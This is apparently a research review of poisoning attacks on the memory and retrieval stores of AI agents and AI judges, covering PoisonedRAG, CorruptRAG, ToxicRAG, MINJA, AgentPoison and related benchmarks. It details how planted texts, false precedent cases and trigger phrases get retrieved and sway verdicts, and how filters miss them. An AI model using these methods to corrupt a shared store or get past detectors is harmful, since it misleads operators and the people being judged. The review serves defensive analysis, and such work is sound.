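Feedback is a weaker check than an appeal, because the person who rates a result is often the person who asked for it. MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, shows this problem in agents whose users all share one memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who can't edit the memory or change other users' requests. The attacker tries to make the agent confuse two things, for example by answering a question about one patient with another patient's prescription. To do this, the attacker adds text to their requests that leads the agent into the false reasoning, then gradually removes that text from later requests. The agent saves its output each time, so the last records pair an ordinary-looking question with corrupted reasoning.

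One of the three agents shops online and saves a record only when the user is satisfied with the result. That rule hardly hindered the attacker, who could approve the results of their own requests. With GPT-4o as the model, 99.3% of the attacker's requests produced the corrupted reasoning, and the same reasoning then appeared in 98.9% of test requests about the targeted product. A claimant would have the same power over an AI judge that saved a decision as precedent whenever the claimant said it was correct.

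### When the judge stores its own verdicts

With automatic write-back, the system stores the facts of each submission with the judge's verdict, so anyone who can make a submission can add a case. The attacker controls the facts and any wording that the judge repeats in its rationale, but must first get the judge to return a false verdict. If a submission designed to confuse the judge succeeds, the error becomes a precedent for later submissions.

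Few judges work this way yet. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that gather evidence and run checks before giving a verdict. It describes their memory as a loop in which the judge writes down its findings, filters or condenses them, and reads them back when it needs them. Most of the judges it reviews keep only a short buffer that lasts for one evaluation.

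A few AI judges have experience memory, which carries lessons from earlier cases to later ones. FACT-AUDIT, which tests how well models check facts, adds weak results to a pool of failures. Another system, which criticises answers about tables, adds to its set of critique templates after a successful critique. You et al. call these updates outcome-triggered, because the result of an evaluation decides whether the system stores anything. The system stores the lesson without review, so if the judge was wrong about the result, it stores the wrong lesson, and later steps condense and retrieve that lesson like any other. You et al. warn that memory can preserve mistakes across cases, and they point to tests of one early judge in which the memory modules brought little benefit and may have spread errors.

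CyberJurors, the simulated marketplace jury, has a milder form of write-back. Sun and colleagues automatically add its model-written guidelines to the precedent base, but the verdicts behind them come from human jurors. An attacker who got onto a jury could therefore try to influence the guideline as well as the vote.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the most systematic account of how agents write to memory. It identifies four write channels and nine weaknesses that open them to attack. The middle column of the table is an inference, because the paper covers personal agents and excludes direct access and memories shared by several users.

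| Write channel in an agent | Possible counterpart in a case store | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the agent reads tells it to save something | A submission contains an order to file it as a precedent, and the judge has permission to write | The model can't reliably tell instructions from data |
| A standing instruction tells the agent to save useful information | The judge picks out "instructive" cases for the store | The instruction is vague; the model loses track of which source a statement came from |
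| The system condenses a long history into a summary | A model turns a discussion or a batch of cases into a guideline | The summary ignores who said what; an outsider can trigger it with long input |
| The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure | The judge turns decided cases into a rule or template | Nothing checks the new procedure; each use that runs without error reinforces it |

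The remaining two weaknesses affect the first three channels. The model's input mixes text from trusted and untrusted sources, and nothing checks a record between the decision to save it and when it enters memory. An operator can close the first channel by not letting the judge write to the store. The third is harder, since a model may write rationales and guidelines even where people make every decision.

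Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 attacks hidden in emails, web pages, files and similar material. They ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same underlying model. They counted an attack as successful if the false content reached memory, which happened in 34.3% of attempts on OpenClaw and 66.7% on Hermes. Of the entries that got in, 17.4% on OpenClaw and 64.7% on Hermes changed the agent's behaviour in a later session. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search. A judge that retrieves cases for every submission is closer to Hermes in how often it reads its memory.

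One of the six kinds of attack, which Dash and colleagues call false precedent insertion, closely resembles a poisoned case. The attacker fabricates the record of a past task that supposedly went well. OpenClaw stored the record in 31.7% of attempts and acted on 11.7% of those it stored. Hermes stored it in 73.3% of attempts and acted on 35.5% of those. Overall, about 4% of attempts on OpenClaw and 26% on Hermes succeeded.

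Existing filters missed many of these attacks. PromptArmor, the best of the four detectors, screens incoming text with a large language model. It caught 84.4% of the attacks with overt signs such as commands, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary content, a group that includes false precedents. A poisoned case needs no command, so the lower figure is the better guide to how well the filter would protect a case store.

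### Surviving until retrieval

The agents in the MINJA experiments had small memories. For each pair of items the attacker wanted confused, the medical and shopping agents received 15 requests from the attacker, mixed with 50 from ordinary users. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, the attack success rate on one set of hospital records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On the shopping agent, it fell only from 98.9% to 97.8%. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions about different patients are so short and similar that uncorrupted records crowd out the corrupted ones. Routine claims may be similar to each other in the same way.

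Many memory systems also rewrite what they store. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems that extract the important facts from a conversation and discard the rest, each holding 2,000 harmless entries. Earlier attacks mostly failed on these systems. MINJA's attack success rate was at most 26% and AgentPoison's at most 31%, with most results close to zero. The extraction step dropped the attacker's trigger phrase, changed its wording or stored it separately from the false information.

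Wang and colleagues then designed an attack to survive extraction. A single planted record, written so that the system would keep its parts together, succeeded in 77% to 95% of tests across three agents. In another test, with up to 7,000 harmless entries, the planted record still ranked first in the search more than 95% of the time. Extraction therefore hinders attacks that ignore it but offers little protection against one designed to get past it. CaseLaw's NoteCap model also condenses each post, but it is designed to keep suspicious passages word for word, so some of the attacker's wording would survive.

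These rates apply only to requests that contain the attacker's trigger phrase. A student or claimant seeking wrongful approval can easily include the phrase, because they also write the later submission. Someone who wants a rival's post blocked doesn't write that post, so they would need a planted case that matches it without the phrase.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed false content through all the stages, from storage to later behaviour. They gave agents 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, using five memory systems. The attacker added one text to the result of one tool call and did nothing more. In sequences from a single domain, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, the losses at each stage were large:

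- Some form of the text entered memory in 61% to 99% of runs, depending on the memory system.
- The agent retrieved it in 33% to 90% of later tasks.
- The agent did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks, or 9% to 46% after the researchers tuned the text to each memory system.

A fuller memory weakened the attack considerably. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues loaded about 50 earlier conversations into memory before running task sequences that mixed the domains. The attacker's behaviour appeared in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with one memory system. But a low rate per task can still add up over a long sequence, and with the memory system Memora the behaviour appeared at least once in 45% of runs.

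MemoryDojo also provides evidence that write-back can multiply false content. When an agent acts on a planted record and saves the session, it creates a second record with the same false content. In the single-domain tests, such descendants were present in 18% to 40% of the later tasks where the agent retrieved any false content, and in 37% to 63% with the tuned texts. A judge that stores its own verdicts could multiply a poisoned case in the same way, and deleting the original would leave the descendants in place.

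### From agents to judges

The agent experiments support two conclusions that should apply to judges. First, similarity search doesn't take a record's source into account, so a planted record is as likely to be retrieved as an equally similar genuine one. Second, getting a record stored is much easier than changing a later decision, so a high injection rate alone is weak evidence that an attack is dangerous.

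It is hard to tell from these tests how much a planted case would sway a judge. The attacks often had to make an agent do something its user never asked for, such as sending data elsewhere, whereas a poisoned case only has to move a judge from one permitted answer to another. In the refund experiments, recorded verdicts did this easily on close calls. Case stores are also shared by design, so one record can affect everyone with a similar submission. But a planted case in a store of 40,000 faces far more competition for retrieval than it would in most of these tests, unless it nearly copies the submission.

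Stores differ most in whether a person reviews every case before it enters. If someone does, an attacker can't rely on a model carelessly saving a case, and has to deceive the reviewer, use false evidence or be the reviewer. None of these experiments included a human reviewer, so they don't show how often that would work. Human review is also expensive, especially for a large store.

A reviewer of cases has one advantage over a filter on agent memory. When a poisoned case has a false verdict, the verdict already contradicts the facts when the case arrives, and a reviewer who applies the rules to those facts can notice. Gao, Xia and colleagues studied memory filters in a separate paper also called *MemPoison* (2026). A filter that uses a model sees the new record, a label for its source and a summary of the existing memory, but not the future request that will make the record harmful, so some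 records look harmless on arrival. The reviewer's advantage shrinks in discretionary cases, where either verdict could be defensible and where judges rely on precedent the most.

The evidence on these write paths comes from experiments. The real-world incidents that Dash and colleagues cite, involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, concern the memory of AI assistants, not stores used for moderation, grading or claims. Tampering with a case store could also pass for ordinary error, because a verdict that an insider falsified looks the same as one that a moderator got wrong, unless the operator has recorded who changed the verdict and when.

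## Inserting false cases

A false case in the store changes a verdict only if the search returns it for the intended submission and the judge follows it. Most measurements of how often planted records meet both conditions come from question answering, where a model looks up texts in a large collection to answer a factual question. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, stated the two conditions formally and met both with five planted texts per question in collections of millions. Later researchers succeeded with a single text, but they also found that success drops sharply when enough correct texts compete for places in the search results.

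### The two conditions

The attacker in PoisonedRAG picks a question Q and a wrong answer R, then adds a set of planted texts G to the collection D. This attacker cannot read the collection or query the model that answers. Write E(Q; D ∪ G) for the k texts that the search returns from the enlarged collection, and LLM(Q; E) for the answer the model gives after reading them. With M target questions, the attacker wants to maximise

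(1/M) Σᵢ I[ LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ ]

where I is 1 if the answer is the one the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise. The result is the attack success rate. Solving this directly is impractical without access to the model, so Zou and colleagues replace it with two conditions on each planted text P:

- **Retrieval condition:** P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ G). The text ranks in the top k for the target question.
- **Generation condition:** LLM(Q; {P}) = R. The model gives the wanted answer when P is the only text it reads.

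The generation condition is a proxy for what the attacker needs, because in use the model reads P along with k − 1 other texts. Zou and colleagues reason that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside others. They call both conditions necessary, but strictly only retrieval is. A text too weak to produce the attacker's answer by itself might still change the model's output when combined with others, and one that works by itself may fail when the model also reads genuine texts. Much of the later research is about that second possibility.

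A text can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. A copy of the question ranks very high but contains no answer, while a persuasive false passage may be worded too differently from the question to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore build each text from two parts, one that states the false claim and one that brings the whole text closer to the question without changing the claim. This works because the embedding represents the whole text, so a part that adds nothing to the argument can still improve the rank. In the basic version, the second part restates the question, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the embedding model. In another version, the attacker knows the model's parameters and tunes the second part to them.

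Attacks that meet only one condition do worse. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with Wikipedia as the collection, planted texts that only repeated the question filled all five places in the search results but produced the wanted answer 3% of the time. False passages without the repeated question filled 48% of the places and succeeded 69% of the time. Texts that combined the two filled 96% and succeeded 97% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, false passages without the repeated question filled 99% of the places and succeeded every time. A text can therefore rank high just by being on the same subject as the question, as a near-copy of a submission in a case store is by design.

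### Five texts in a collection of millions

Zou and colleagues took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets. For each question, GPT-4 proposed a wrong answer and wrote five false passages to support it, the same number of texts that the search returned. Without an attack, the default model, Google's PaLM 2, answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly, depending on the dataset. The table gives the range of success rates across eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2.

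| Dataset | Texts in the collection | Success, embedding model unknown | Success, embedding model known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 88–97% | 94–99% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 93–99% | 91–99% |
| MS-MARCO (Bing searches) | 8,841,823 | 89–96% | 74–93% |

Knowing the embedding model helped attackers little, because the texts from the basic attack already filled nearly every retrieval slot. Even in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the basic attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of the questions.

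These numbers depend a lot on the search returning five texts, the same number that were planted. The model therefore usually read only false texts, much as the judge in the refund experiments saw three cases with the same verdict. When the search returned 50 texts instead, about a tenth of them were false, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. The rate probably stayed that high because few of the other texts answered the question.

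The defences that Zou and colleagues tried had modest effects:

- Rewording the question before the search lowered the basic attack's success from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.
- Removing exact duplicates changed nothing, because GPT-4 had worded every passage differently.
- Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a text, could not separate the planted texts from the genuine ones without also flagging many genuine ones.
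- Two retrieval designs that check whether the retrieved texts are relevant left success at 73% to 87%. The planted texts were relevant, just false.

An agent that chose its own searches was harder to mislead, with success between 52% and 72%.

The basic attack's planted texts appeared in the results for only 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and they changed none of the answers. An operator who watches only overall accuracy would be unlikely to notice the attack.

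One of these experiments does end in a verdict. In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the model decides whether the retrieved texts support a claim, refute it or leave it open. The basic attack produced the wrong verdict on 97 of 100 claims, and the version tuned to the embedding model did so on 88. This result doesn't carry over directly to AI judges, because the model was told to report what the retrieved texts show, and it follows that instruction when it reads five false texts and reports that they support a false claim. A judge also has rules to apply to a submission, which give it more grounds for disagreeing with what it retrieves, although the refund experiments show that it often fails to.

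### One text instead of five

Planting five texts for every question is conspicuous, and in a case store it could mean getting five false cases past a reviewer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, allowed the attacker only one per question. A single PoisonedRAG text reached the top five for 99% of the target questions from Natural Questions, but it produced the wanted answer for only 52% to 69% of them across four OpenAI models. The other four retrieved texts were now genuine, and some of them gave the right answer.

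CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, directly counters the correct texts retrieved alongside the planted one. The planted text mentions the correct answer and dismisses it as out of date, so the attacker must know that answer. With one such text per question, the attack succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions across three datasets and four models. Adding texts that supported the right answer also weakened CorruptRAG less than PoisonedRAG. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, while the rates for the two versions of CorruptRAG fell from 97% and 95% to about 80%.

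They also asked a language model to pick out the malicious texts. It caught 95% of the planted texts that contained an explicit command but only 10% of CorruptRAG's, and it wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless texts.

*ToxicRAG*, by Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind CaseLaw, extended the idea. Its planted text tells a short story in which invented events overturn the old answer and a list of institutions endorses the new one. With one text per question and four small open models, ToxicRAG succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS-MARCO. Under the same limit, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 22% to 46% across the three datasets and CorruptRAG on 28% to 77%.

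I would be wrong to read these as rates for a real collection, and so would anyone else.

The Natural Questions collection held about 120 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was false. An average search returned more than two planted texts, at most one of which was written for the question being asked. Even with the same answering model, embedding model and settings, ToxicRAG succeeded on 88% of the Natural Questions items in one run and 71% in another. That gap is larger than its lead over the best rival on any dataset, so the ranking of the newer attacks is uncertain. The weakness of a single PoisonedRAG text is more certain, since both teams found it.

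The MS-MARCO results separate the two conditions more cleanly because that collection held 9,139 genuine passages. PoisonedRAG got a planted text into the top five for 88% of questions and succeeded on 34% to 43%. ToxicRAG did so for only 66% but succeeded on 61% to 63%. Both retrieval figures count any planted text, including those written for other questions. The story seems to have lowered ToxicRAG's retrieval rate, but the wrong answer nearly always followed when the search did return a planted text, so a text that ranks less reliably can do more damage if it is more persuasive.

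### When correct texts compete

These attacks used different models, questions and collections, which makes their success rates hard to compare. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reran 13 attacks under common conditions, with GPT-4o-mini as the default model and five texts retrieved per search. It used five question-answering datasets and two expanded versions of each, one with 5 correct texts added for every target question and the other with 30.

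The figures below are for Natural Questions. "Places" is the share of the five search results that were planted texts. The CorruptRAG rows are for the version in which a language model rewrites the planted text as ordinary prose.

| | Original | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, places | 96% | 48% | 19% |
| PoisonedRAG, success | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, places | 95% | 40% | 17% |
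| CorruptRAG, success | 88% | 50% | 20% |

PoisonedRAG's success rate had already fallen from the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported to 62% before any correct text was added. Its texts still filled 96% of the retrieved places, so retrieval did not cause the drop. Zhang, Xin and colleagues attribute much of it to their use of GPT-4o-mini to generate the false passages, which were often unpersuasive. With GPT-4.1, the success rate rose to 84%. This part of the drop gives operators little protection, because an attacker can use a better model.

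The fall from 62% to 3% has a different cause. Only 500 or 3,000 texts were added to a collection of 2.7 million, but they were all close to the target questions. Zhang, Xin and colleagues also put the target question at the start of each added text, which gave the correct texts the same advantage in the search as the planted ones. The results look much like random selection among equally close texts, in which five planted texts would fill 50% of the places if there were ten texts in total and 14% if there were 35; they actually filled 48% and 19%. Genuine texts don't normally begin with the user's question, so in an ordinary collection they would compete less well with planted ones, and the protection would be weaker than the table indicates.

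The correct texts also changed how the model responded to the false ones. With five correct texts added, PoisonedRAG's texts still filled almost half the places, but the model gave the attacker's answer 11% of the time and the right answer 65% of the time. CorruptRAG's texts filled slightly fewer places, but the attack succeeded far more often, which fits its design.

The success of some attacks depended heavily on the similarity measure. Phantom, which tries to make a system refuse any question containing a chosen phrase, never succeeded on Natural Questions under cosine similarity but succeeded 97% of the time under the dot product, which is cosine similarity without the division by length. An attacker can raise a dot product by making the planted text's embedding longer, but cosine similarity ignores length. Most of the case stores described earlier rank by cosine similarity or straight-line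 distance, so they don't have this weakness.

Planted texts written for a simple search also worked against several more elaborate retrieval designs. FLARE was an exception. It searches only when the model is unsure of its answer, so it often never retrieves the planted text. A judge could likewise skip its case store when a submission is clear, but it would still consult the store on close calls, where recorded verdicts had the most influence in the refund experiments.

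Zhang, Xin and colleagues also compared ten models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed planted texts that contained an explicit command 65% of the time, while the other nine followed them 83% to 94% of the time. The template version of CorruptRAG, which only makes false statements, succeeded against Claude 85% of the time and against the others 82% to 91% of the time. A poisoned case doesn't need to contain a command, so resistance to commands would probably do little to protect an AI judge.

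TrustRAG was the most effective of the seven defences. It groups the retrieved texts to filter out suspicious ones, then has the model weigh the rest against its own knowledge. It cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on the original Natural Questions from 62% to 5%. Accuracy under attack was 68%, compared with 82% with no attack and no defence. The filter often removed every retrieved text, including harmless ones, so an AI judge using it would often have to decide without precedents.

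### False evidence beside sound evidence

The benchmark changed the search results and what the model read at the same time. In most of their experiments for *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) skipped the search and chose the documents the model read. They used 49 health questions with evidence-based answers, 22 about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Some of the documents were real web pages that assessors had judged helpful or harmful. Others came from language models told to mislead.

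On the general health questions, GPT-4.1 was right 88.9% of the time with no documents and 98.2% with one helpful document. Its accuracy fell to 37.7% when the only document was a harmful web page, and to 4.4% when it was one that a model had written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer. GPT-5 also answered most of the questions correctly without documents, but its accuracy fell to 2.6% with a document of this last kind.

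Adding one helpful document alongside the false one partly restored accuracy. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 1.7% to 39.1% when the helpful document came first and to 45.0% when it came second. The order of the documents made little difference. The wording of the questions leaned towards the right answer, so these figures are on the high side.

The proportion of false passages mattered more. When GPT-4.1 read ten passages, eight from the same made-to-order false documents and two helpful, it answered about 4% of the general health questions correctly. With eight helpful passages and two false ones, it answered all of them correctly. The majority always came first, which slightly confounds the comparison, and there were so few questions that one answer changes the score by about four percentage points, but the difference is far too large for either to explain.

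GPT-4.1 did better on COVID-19, where it was right 19.2% of the time after reading one of the custom-written false documents. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models more heavily to resist misinformation about the pandemic. Developers will not have done the same for an operator's own refund policy or moderation rules, so a judge's accuracy may be closer to the general health results than to the COVID-19 ones.

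### What changes in a case store

A stored case can be written as a pair (x, y), where x is the facts and y is the recorded verdict. For a submission s and a wanted verdict v, the two conditions become:

- **Retrieval condition:** (x, y) is among the k stored cases that the search returns for s.
- **Verdict condition:** the judge gives v after reading s and the cases returned with it.

When the embedding is computed from the facts alone, as in CaseLaw, the verdict y doesn't affect the similarity score, so only the facts x matter for the retrieval condition. PoisonedRAG needed a two-part text because a single passage had to meet both the retrieval condition and the generation condition. A case store already keeps the two parts in separate fields, so an attacker who closely copies the facts of a submission and records the wrong verdict has a case that may meet both conditions.

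Such a case need not contain any false statements about the world. In question answering, the planted text has to assert something untrue that a fact-checker could look up, such as the wrong name for a company's chief executive. But the Steam customer who wanted a refund after 120 hours of play could easily have existed. The record's only error was the word "approve", and finding it requires applying the refund policy to the facts. The record also contains no instruction to the judge.

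The refund experiments are still the best evidence on the verdict condition, but their approval rates are not comparable with the success rates from question answering. Attacks on question answering start from a success rate of nearly zero, because a system rarely gives one particular wrong answer by chance. A judge with two possible verdicts sometimes gives the one the attacker wants without an attack, so the attacker's gain is the change in the rate. Compared with seeing no past cases, three false near-copies raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 18.5 percentage points or lowered it by 49.5.

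CorruptRAG's tactic of dismissing competing texts could also work against any store whose rationales the judge reads. A false rationale might claim that the policy has changed and that older decisions no longer apply. The claim would look routine because operators do change their policies. It would have no effect in CaseLaw, where no model reads the rationale and the attacker only needs to plant enough cases to win the vote.

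### What is harder in a case store

The fixed format makes these attacks harder. ToxicRAG's story is about 200 words of free text, which would not fit in a verdict field that accepts only a few values. CaseLaw also converts each post to a set form before it computes the embedding, which could remove wording that an attacker added only to improve the rank. A store that keeps only facts and verdicts excludes most of the persuasive text in these attacks, but an attacker can still insert a false verdict.

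A smaller store makes planted cases easier to find but may not make them less effective. Class-RAG's main store held 7,050 cases, so five planted ones would make up about 380 times as large a share of it as five texts would of the Natural Questions collection. A reviewer is much more likely to come across them, and an operator can check a larger part of the store. But PoisonedRAG's results barely depended on the size of the collection, and a small store may have few genuine cases near a given submission that could be retrieved instead.

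Balanced retrieval is a more serious obstacle. Class-RAG gives its judge two safe and two unsafe cases however many "safe" ones an attacker plants, which is closer to the even split in the health experiments than to PoisonedRAG, where planted texts could fill the whole retrieved set. A planted case can therefore only replace a safe example with one that looks more like the submission or has a more convincing explanation. The refund experiments never mixed verdicts within a set, so they don't show how large that effect would be.

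By analogy with the benchmark, a planted case should be less effective where it competes with many genuine decided cases like the submission, as it would for a common type of spam. It should be most effective on a new kind of harm or an unusual claim, where the store holds few similar cases. On those submissions, a judge also has the least other guidance, and a moderation team is in the greatest hurry to add cases. Even where the store holds many similar cases, a near-copy of the submission will usually be closer to it than any genuine case. The benchmark removed this advantage by giving the correct texts the same one.

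### The missing test on judges

None of these five studies planted a case in a judge's store, and direct tests of this kind are rare, if any exist. The 13 attacks in the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, and the five others they discuss but leave out of it, all target a system's answers or an agent's actions. The earlier attacks that Lu and colleagues review in *ToxicRAG* also target question answering. The tests of judges' memory that You and colleagues point to in their 2026 survey examine a judge's own errors, with no attacker involved.

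The question-answering experiments tested planted items with a real search, but the items were passages of false information, not past cases. The refund experiments used past cases with false verdicts, but the researchers gave them directly to the judge. Multiplying a retrieval rate from the first set by an effect from the second would give a misleading estimate, because the planted cases that a search retrieves will tend to be the ones that influence the judge most. In the refund experiments, near-copies of the request being judged influenced the judge much more than near-copies of a different request did, and a similarity search also ranks near-copies of the request highest.

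A direct test would add false cases to a working store and keep its genuine ones. The researchers would choose the target submissions in advance, plant one false case for each, then two, then more, and compare the verdicts with those from the unaltered store. The test would also need current models, since the newest one in these five studies is GPT-5.

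## Matching a planted case to a later submission

Someone who plants a case to influence the verdict on their own later submission writes both texts, so they don't have to guess the submission's wording, as they would if they were targeting other people's submissions. Someone who cannot add cases to the store can instead word their submission so that the search returns a genuine case with the verdict they want, but evidence from AI judges suggests that planting a near-copy of one's own submission works much better.

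### Writing both texts

Suppose a customer has a refund claim that falls just outside the rules. The customer drafts the claim, gets a near-copy of it into the store with the verdict "approve", and then sends the real one. The customer needs no knowledge of the embedding model for this, since even a simple keyword search finds near-copies easily. In one of Yao and colleagues' tests, such a search picked three cases for each of 34 requests from a store of 468, and 96 of the 102 cases it picked were near-copies of the request. (The store held at least six near-copies of each request, so there were plenty to find.)

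If the system saves its own decisions as precedents, the customer may not need a false record. They could send a claim that deserves approval, let the judge approve it, and later send the same claim with the decisive fact changed. The stored verdict would be correct, so nobody checking the store would find an error in it. But an accurate record would probably help much less than a false one, because its facts make the second claim look weak by comparison.

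### What a close match is worth

Yao and colleagues measured how much a close match matters in their "own-and-donor" experiment. They took the 65 close-call requests under public policies and, for each, randomly chose another of the 65 under the same policy as its "donor". DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request with three near-copies of it as past cases and, in separate runs, with three near-copies of its donor. The facts and recorded verdicts of these cases varied as in the main experiment. DeepSeek made 5,460 decisions in total, including those in two conditions without past cases.

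| Past cases shown | Label effect, in percentage points | Facts contrast, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of the request | +42.7 [31.5, 53.4] | −29.0 [−42.8, −15.2] |
| Near-copies of the donor | +9.0 [0.0, 16.5] | −22.3 [−34.8, −9.3] |
| Difference | +33.7 [21.9, 45.7] | −6.7 [−22.5, 8.6] |

The recorded verdicts lost about four-fifths of their influence when the cases described a different request under the same policy, but the effect of the cases' facts largely remained. Perhaps the judge treats the verdict on a near-copy as an answer to the request it is judging, which it can't do with a case about a different request. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two sets of cases also differ in their facts and in the rules they rely on.

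Less similar cases may have a larger effect elsewhere. On the fictional policies, clear-cut cases that were not near-copies of the request still produced a label effect of 15 to 23 points, compared with 41 to 46 for near-copies.

These results suggest that a planted case has a strong but narrow effect. It would mainly help a single claim, or a batch of claims written from one template, so someone with ten different weak claims would need to plant at least ten cases. The narrow effect also makes the attack harder to notice, since decisions on other requests under the same policy shift much less. But it means that anyone who wants a rival's submission blocked would have to predict the rival's facts.

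The facts of a planted case have a broader effect than its verdict. Three approvable near-copies of the donor, shown without verdicts, lowered approval by 24.1 points [−33.3, −14.9] compared with a search that returned nothing. An attacker who wanted to hurt other claimants might therefore fill the store with strong, correctly decided claims. Nobody seems to have tested this as an attack, and their "approve" verdicts would probably offset part of the drop.

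An agent's memory search is also far more likely to return a planted memory when a later request is close to the attacker's goal. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), where the attacker wanted the agent to take a particular action, the search returned the planted memory for 94% to 98% of close requests and 13% to 18% of distant ones. The full attack, from planting to action, succeeded on 3% to 66% of close requests and at most 5% of distant ones.

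### Borrowing a genuine case

An attacker who can't write to the store has to use the cases already in it. They might know of a favourable one from published decisions or an earlier claim of their own. They can describe their situation in that case's terms and stress what the two have in common. This works only if the wording changes which cases the search returns and the returned case moves the judgment in the attacker's favour.

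Wording can change search results a great deal. The closest measurement comes from semantic caches, which save a model's answers and reuse one when a new question's embedding is close enough to an old question's. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, attacked an AI agent with such a cache. They built requests that kept their own meaning but had embeddings close to a chosen entry's, and the cache returned that entry 90.6% of the time.

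Much cruder changes also work. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested five embedding models on search over millions of passages. Passages of randomly drawn words, with three copies of the user's question added at the start, ranked in the top five for 53% to 75% of questions, depending on the model. Since cosine similarity is the same in both directions, adding a stored case's words to a submission should also bring the two closer.

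A model that reads the texts is harder to fool with words copied from the question. Tamber and Lin also had two language models rate the relevance of passages from 0 to 3. GPT-4o gave a 2 or 3 to at most 1% of the passages that had the question or its keywords inserted.

Inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage worked far better:

- **Embedding models:** with the sentence at the end, the altered passage ranked in the top five for 54% to 84% of questions.
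- **Rerankers**, which reorder the first results of a search: the altered passage stayed in the top five for 88% to 97%.
- **GPT-4o as relevance judge:** with the sentence at the start, it gave 53.2% of passages a perfect 3 and 97.9% at least a 2. When GPT-4o had also written the passage, 93% to 100% got a perfect score.

A score of 2 is defensible because a passage that answers a question still answers it after someone adds a stray sentence. The perfect scores are harder to justify, especially since GPT-4o gave them to 41.4% of passages even when the added sentence was potentially hateful.

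These models judged relevance and did not decide submissions, but some AI judges, such as Case Law Grounding, use a model's relevance judgments to filter past cases. Tamber and Lin's results suggest that such a filter would remove a planted case that matches a submission only through a few borrowed words, but would often keep one that is mostly on topic.

Even if the search returns the favourable case, the attacker may gain little. A genuine approval has a favourable verdict and facts that deserve it, and in Yao and colleagues' experiments these pull in opposite directions. The attacker's gain is the difference between showing the judge honest approvals and showing it the honest denials that the search might otherwise have returned. Let F̄ be the facts contrast averaged over the conditions where the cases carry verdicts. Then

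A(approvable, "approve") − A(deniable, "deny") = L + F̄

In the own-and-donor experiment, the averages differ by +17.4 points (42.7 − 25.3) for near-copies of the request and by −7.5 points (9.0 − 16.5) for near-copies of the donor. These results have no uncertainty intervals and cover only one model's close calls. They suggest that genuine approvals of a different kind of claim may not help at all. Genuine approvals of nearly the same claim help, but much less than false ones. In the main experiment, replacing honest denials with honest approvals raised approval by 15 points, while relabelling the denials as approvals raised it by 45.

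The result could differ in a system that only counts votes, such as CaseLaw, where a genuine "safe" case that passes its threshold counts in full. The attacker would still need enough such cases to win the vote.

### Tying a case to a phrase

A planted near-copy of a submission mainly helps that one submission. To get the same planted case retrieved for many later submissions, the attacker can put an unusual phrase in the case and repeat it in each submission. If the phrase affects the embedding strongly enough, the search matches texts that share it even when they have little else in common.

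Suppose a submission has the embedding (3, 4, 0) and the phrase adds 12 to the third entry, which is zero for ordinary texts. The planted case has facts unrelated to the submission.

| Stored case | Embedding | Similarity without the phrase in the submission | Similarity with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine case | (5, 12, 0) | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Genuine case | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Planted case with the phrase | (4, −3, 12) | 0 | 0.85 |

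Real embeddings don't add up this neatly, but *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) relies on the same principle. It uses an automated search to find natural-sounding phrases that place the embeddings of any texts containing them close together and far from those of ordinary texts. The attacker needs write access to the store. In the main tests, the attacker also needed full knowledge of the embedding model, although the phrases often worked with other embedding models too. The targets were three AI agents, for autonomous driving, question answering and hospital records, running on GPT-3.5 or Llama 3.

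The attack needed only 20 planted records in a store of about 23,000, 4 in one of about 10,000 and 2 in one of about 700. The paper's abstract gives a poisoning rate below 0.1%, but the rate in the smallest store was about 0.3%. When a request contained the phrase, the search returned only planted records in 81.2% of tests on average. The agent then took the attacker's chosen action 59.4% of the time, and 62.6% of tests ended in the intended harm, such as a collision. The abstract's success rate of over 80% matches the retrieval figure. On requests without the phrase, performance fell by an average of 0.74%, though the accuracy of one version of the question-answering agent fell from 51% to 47%.

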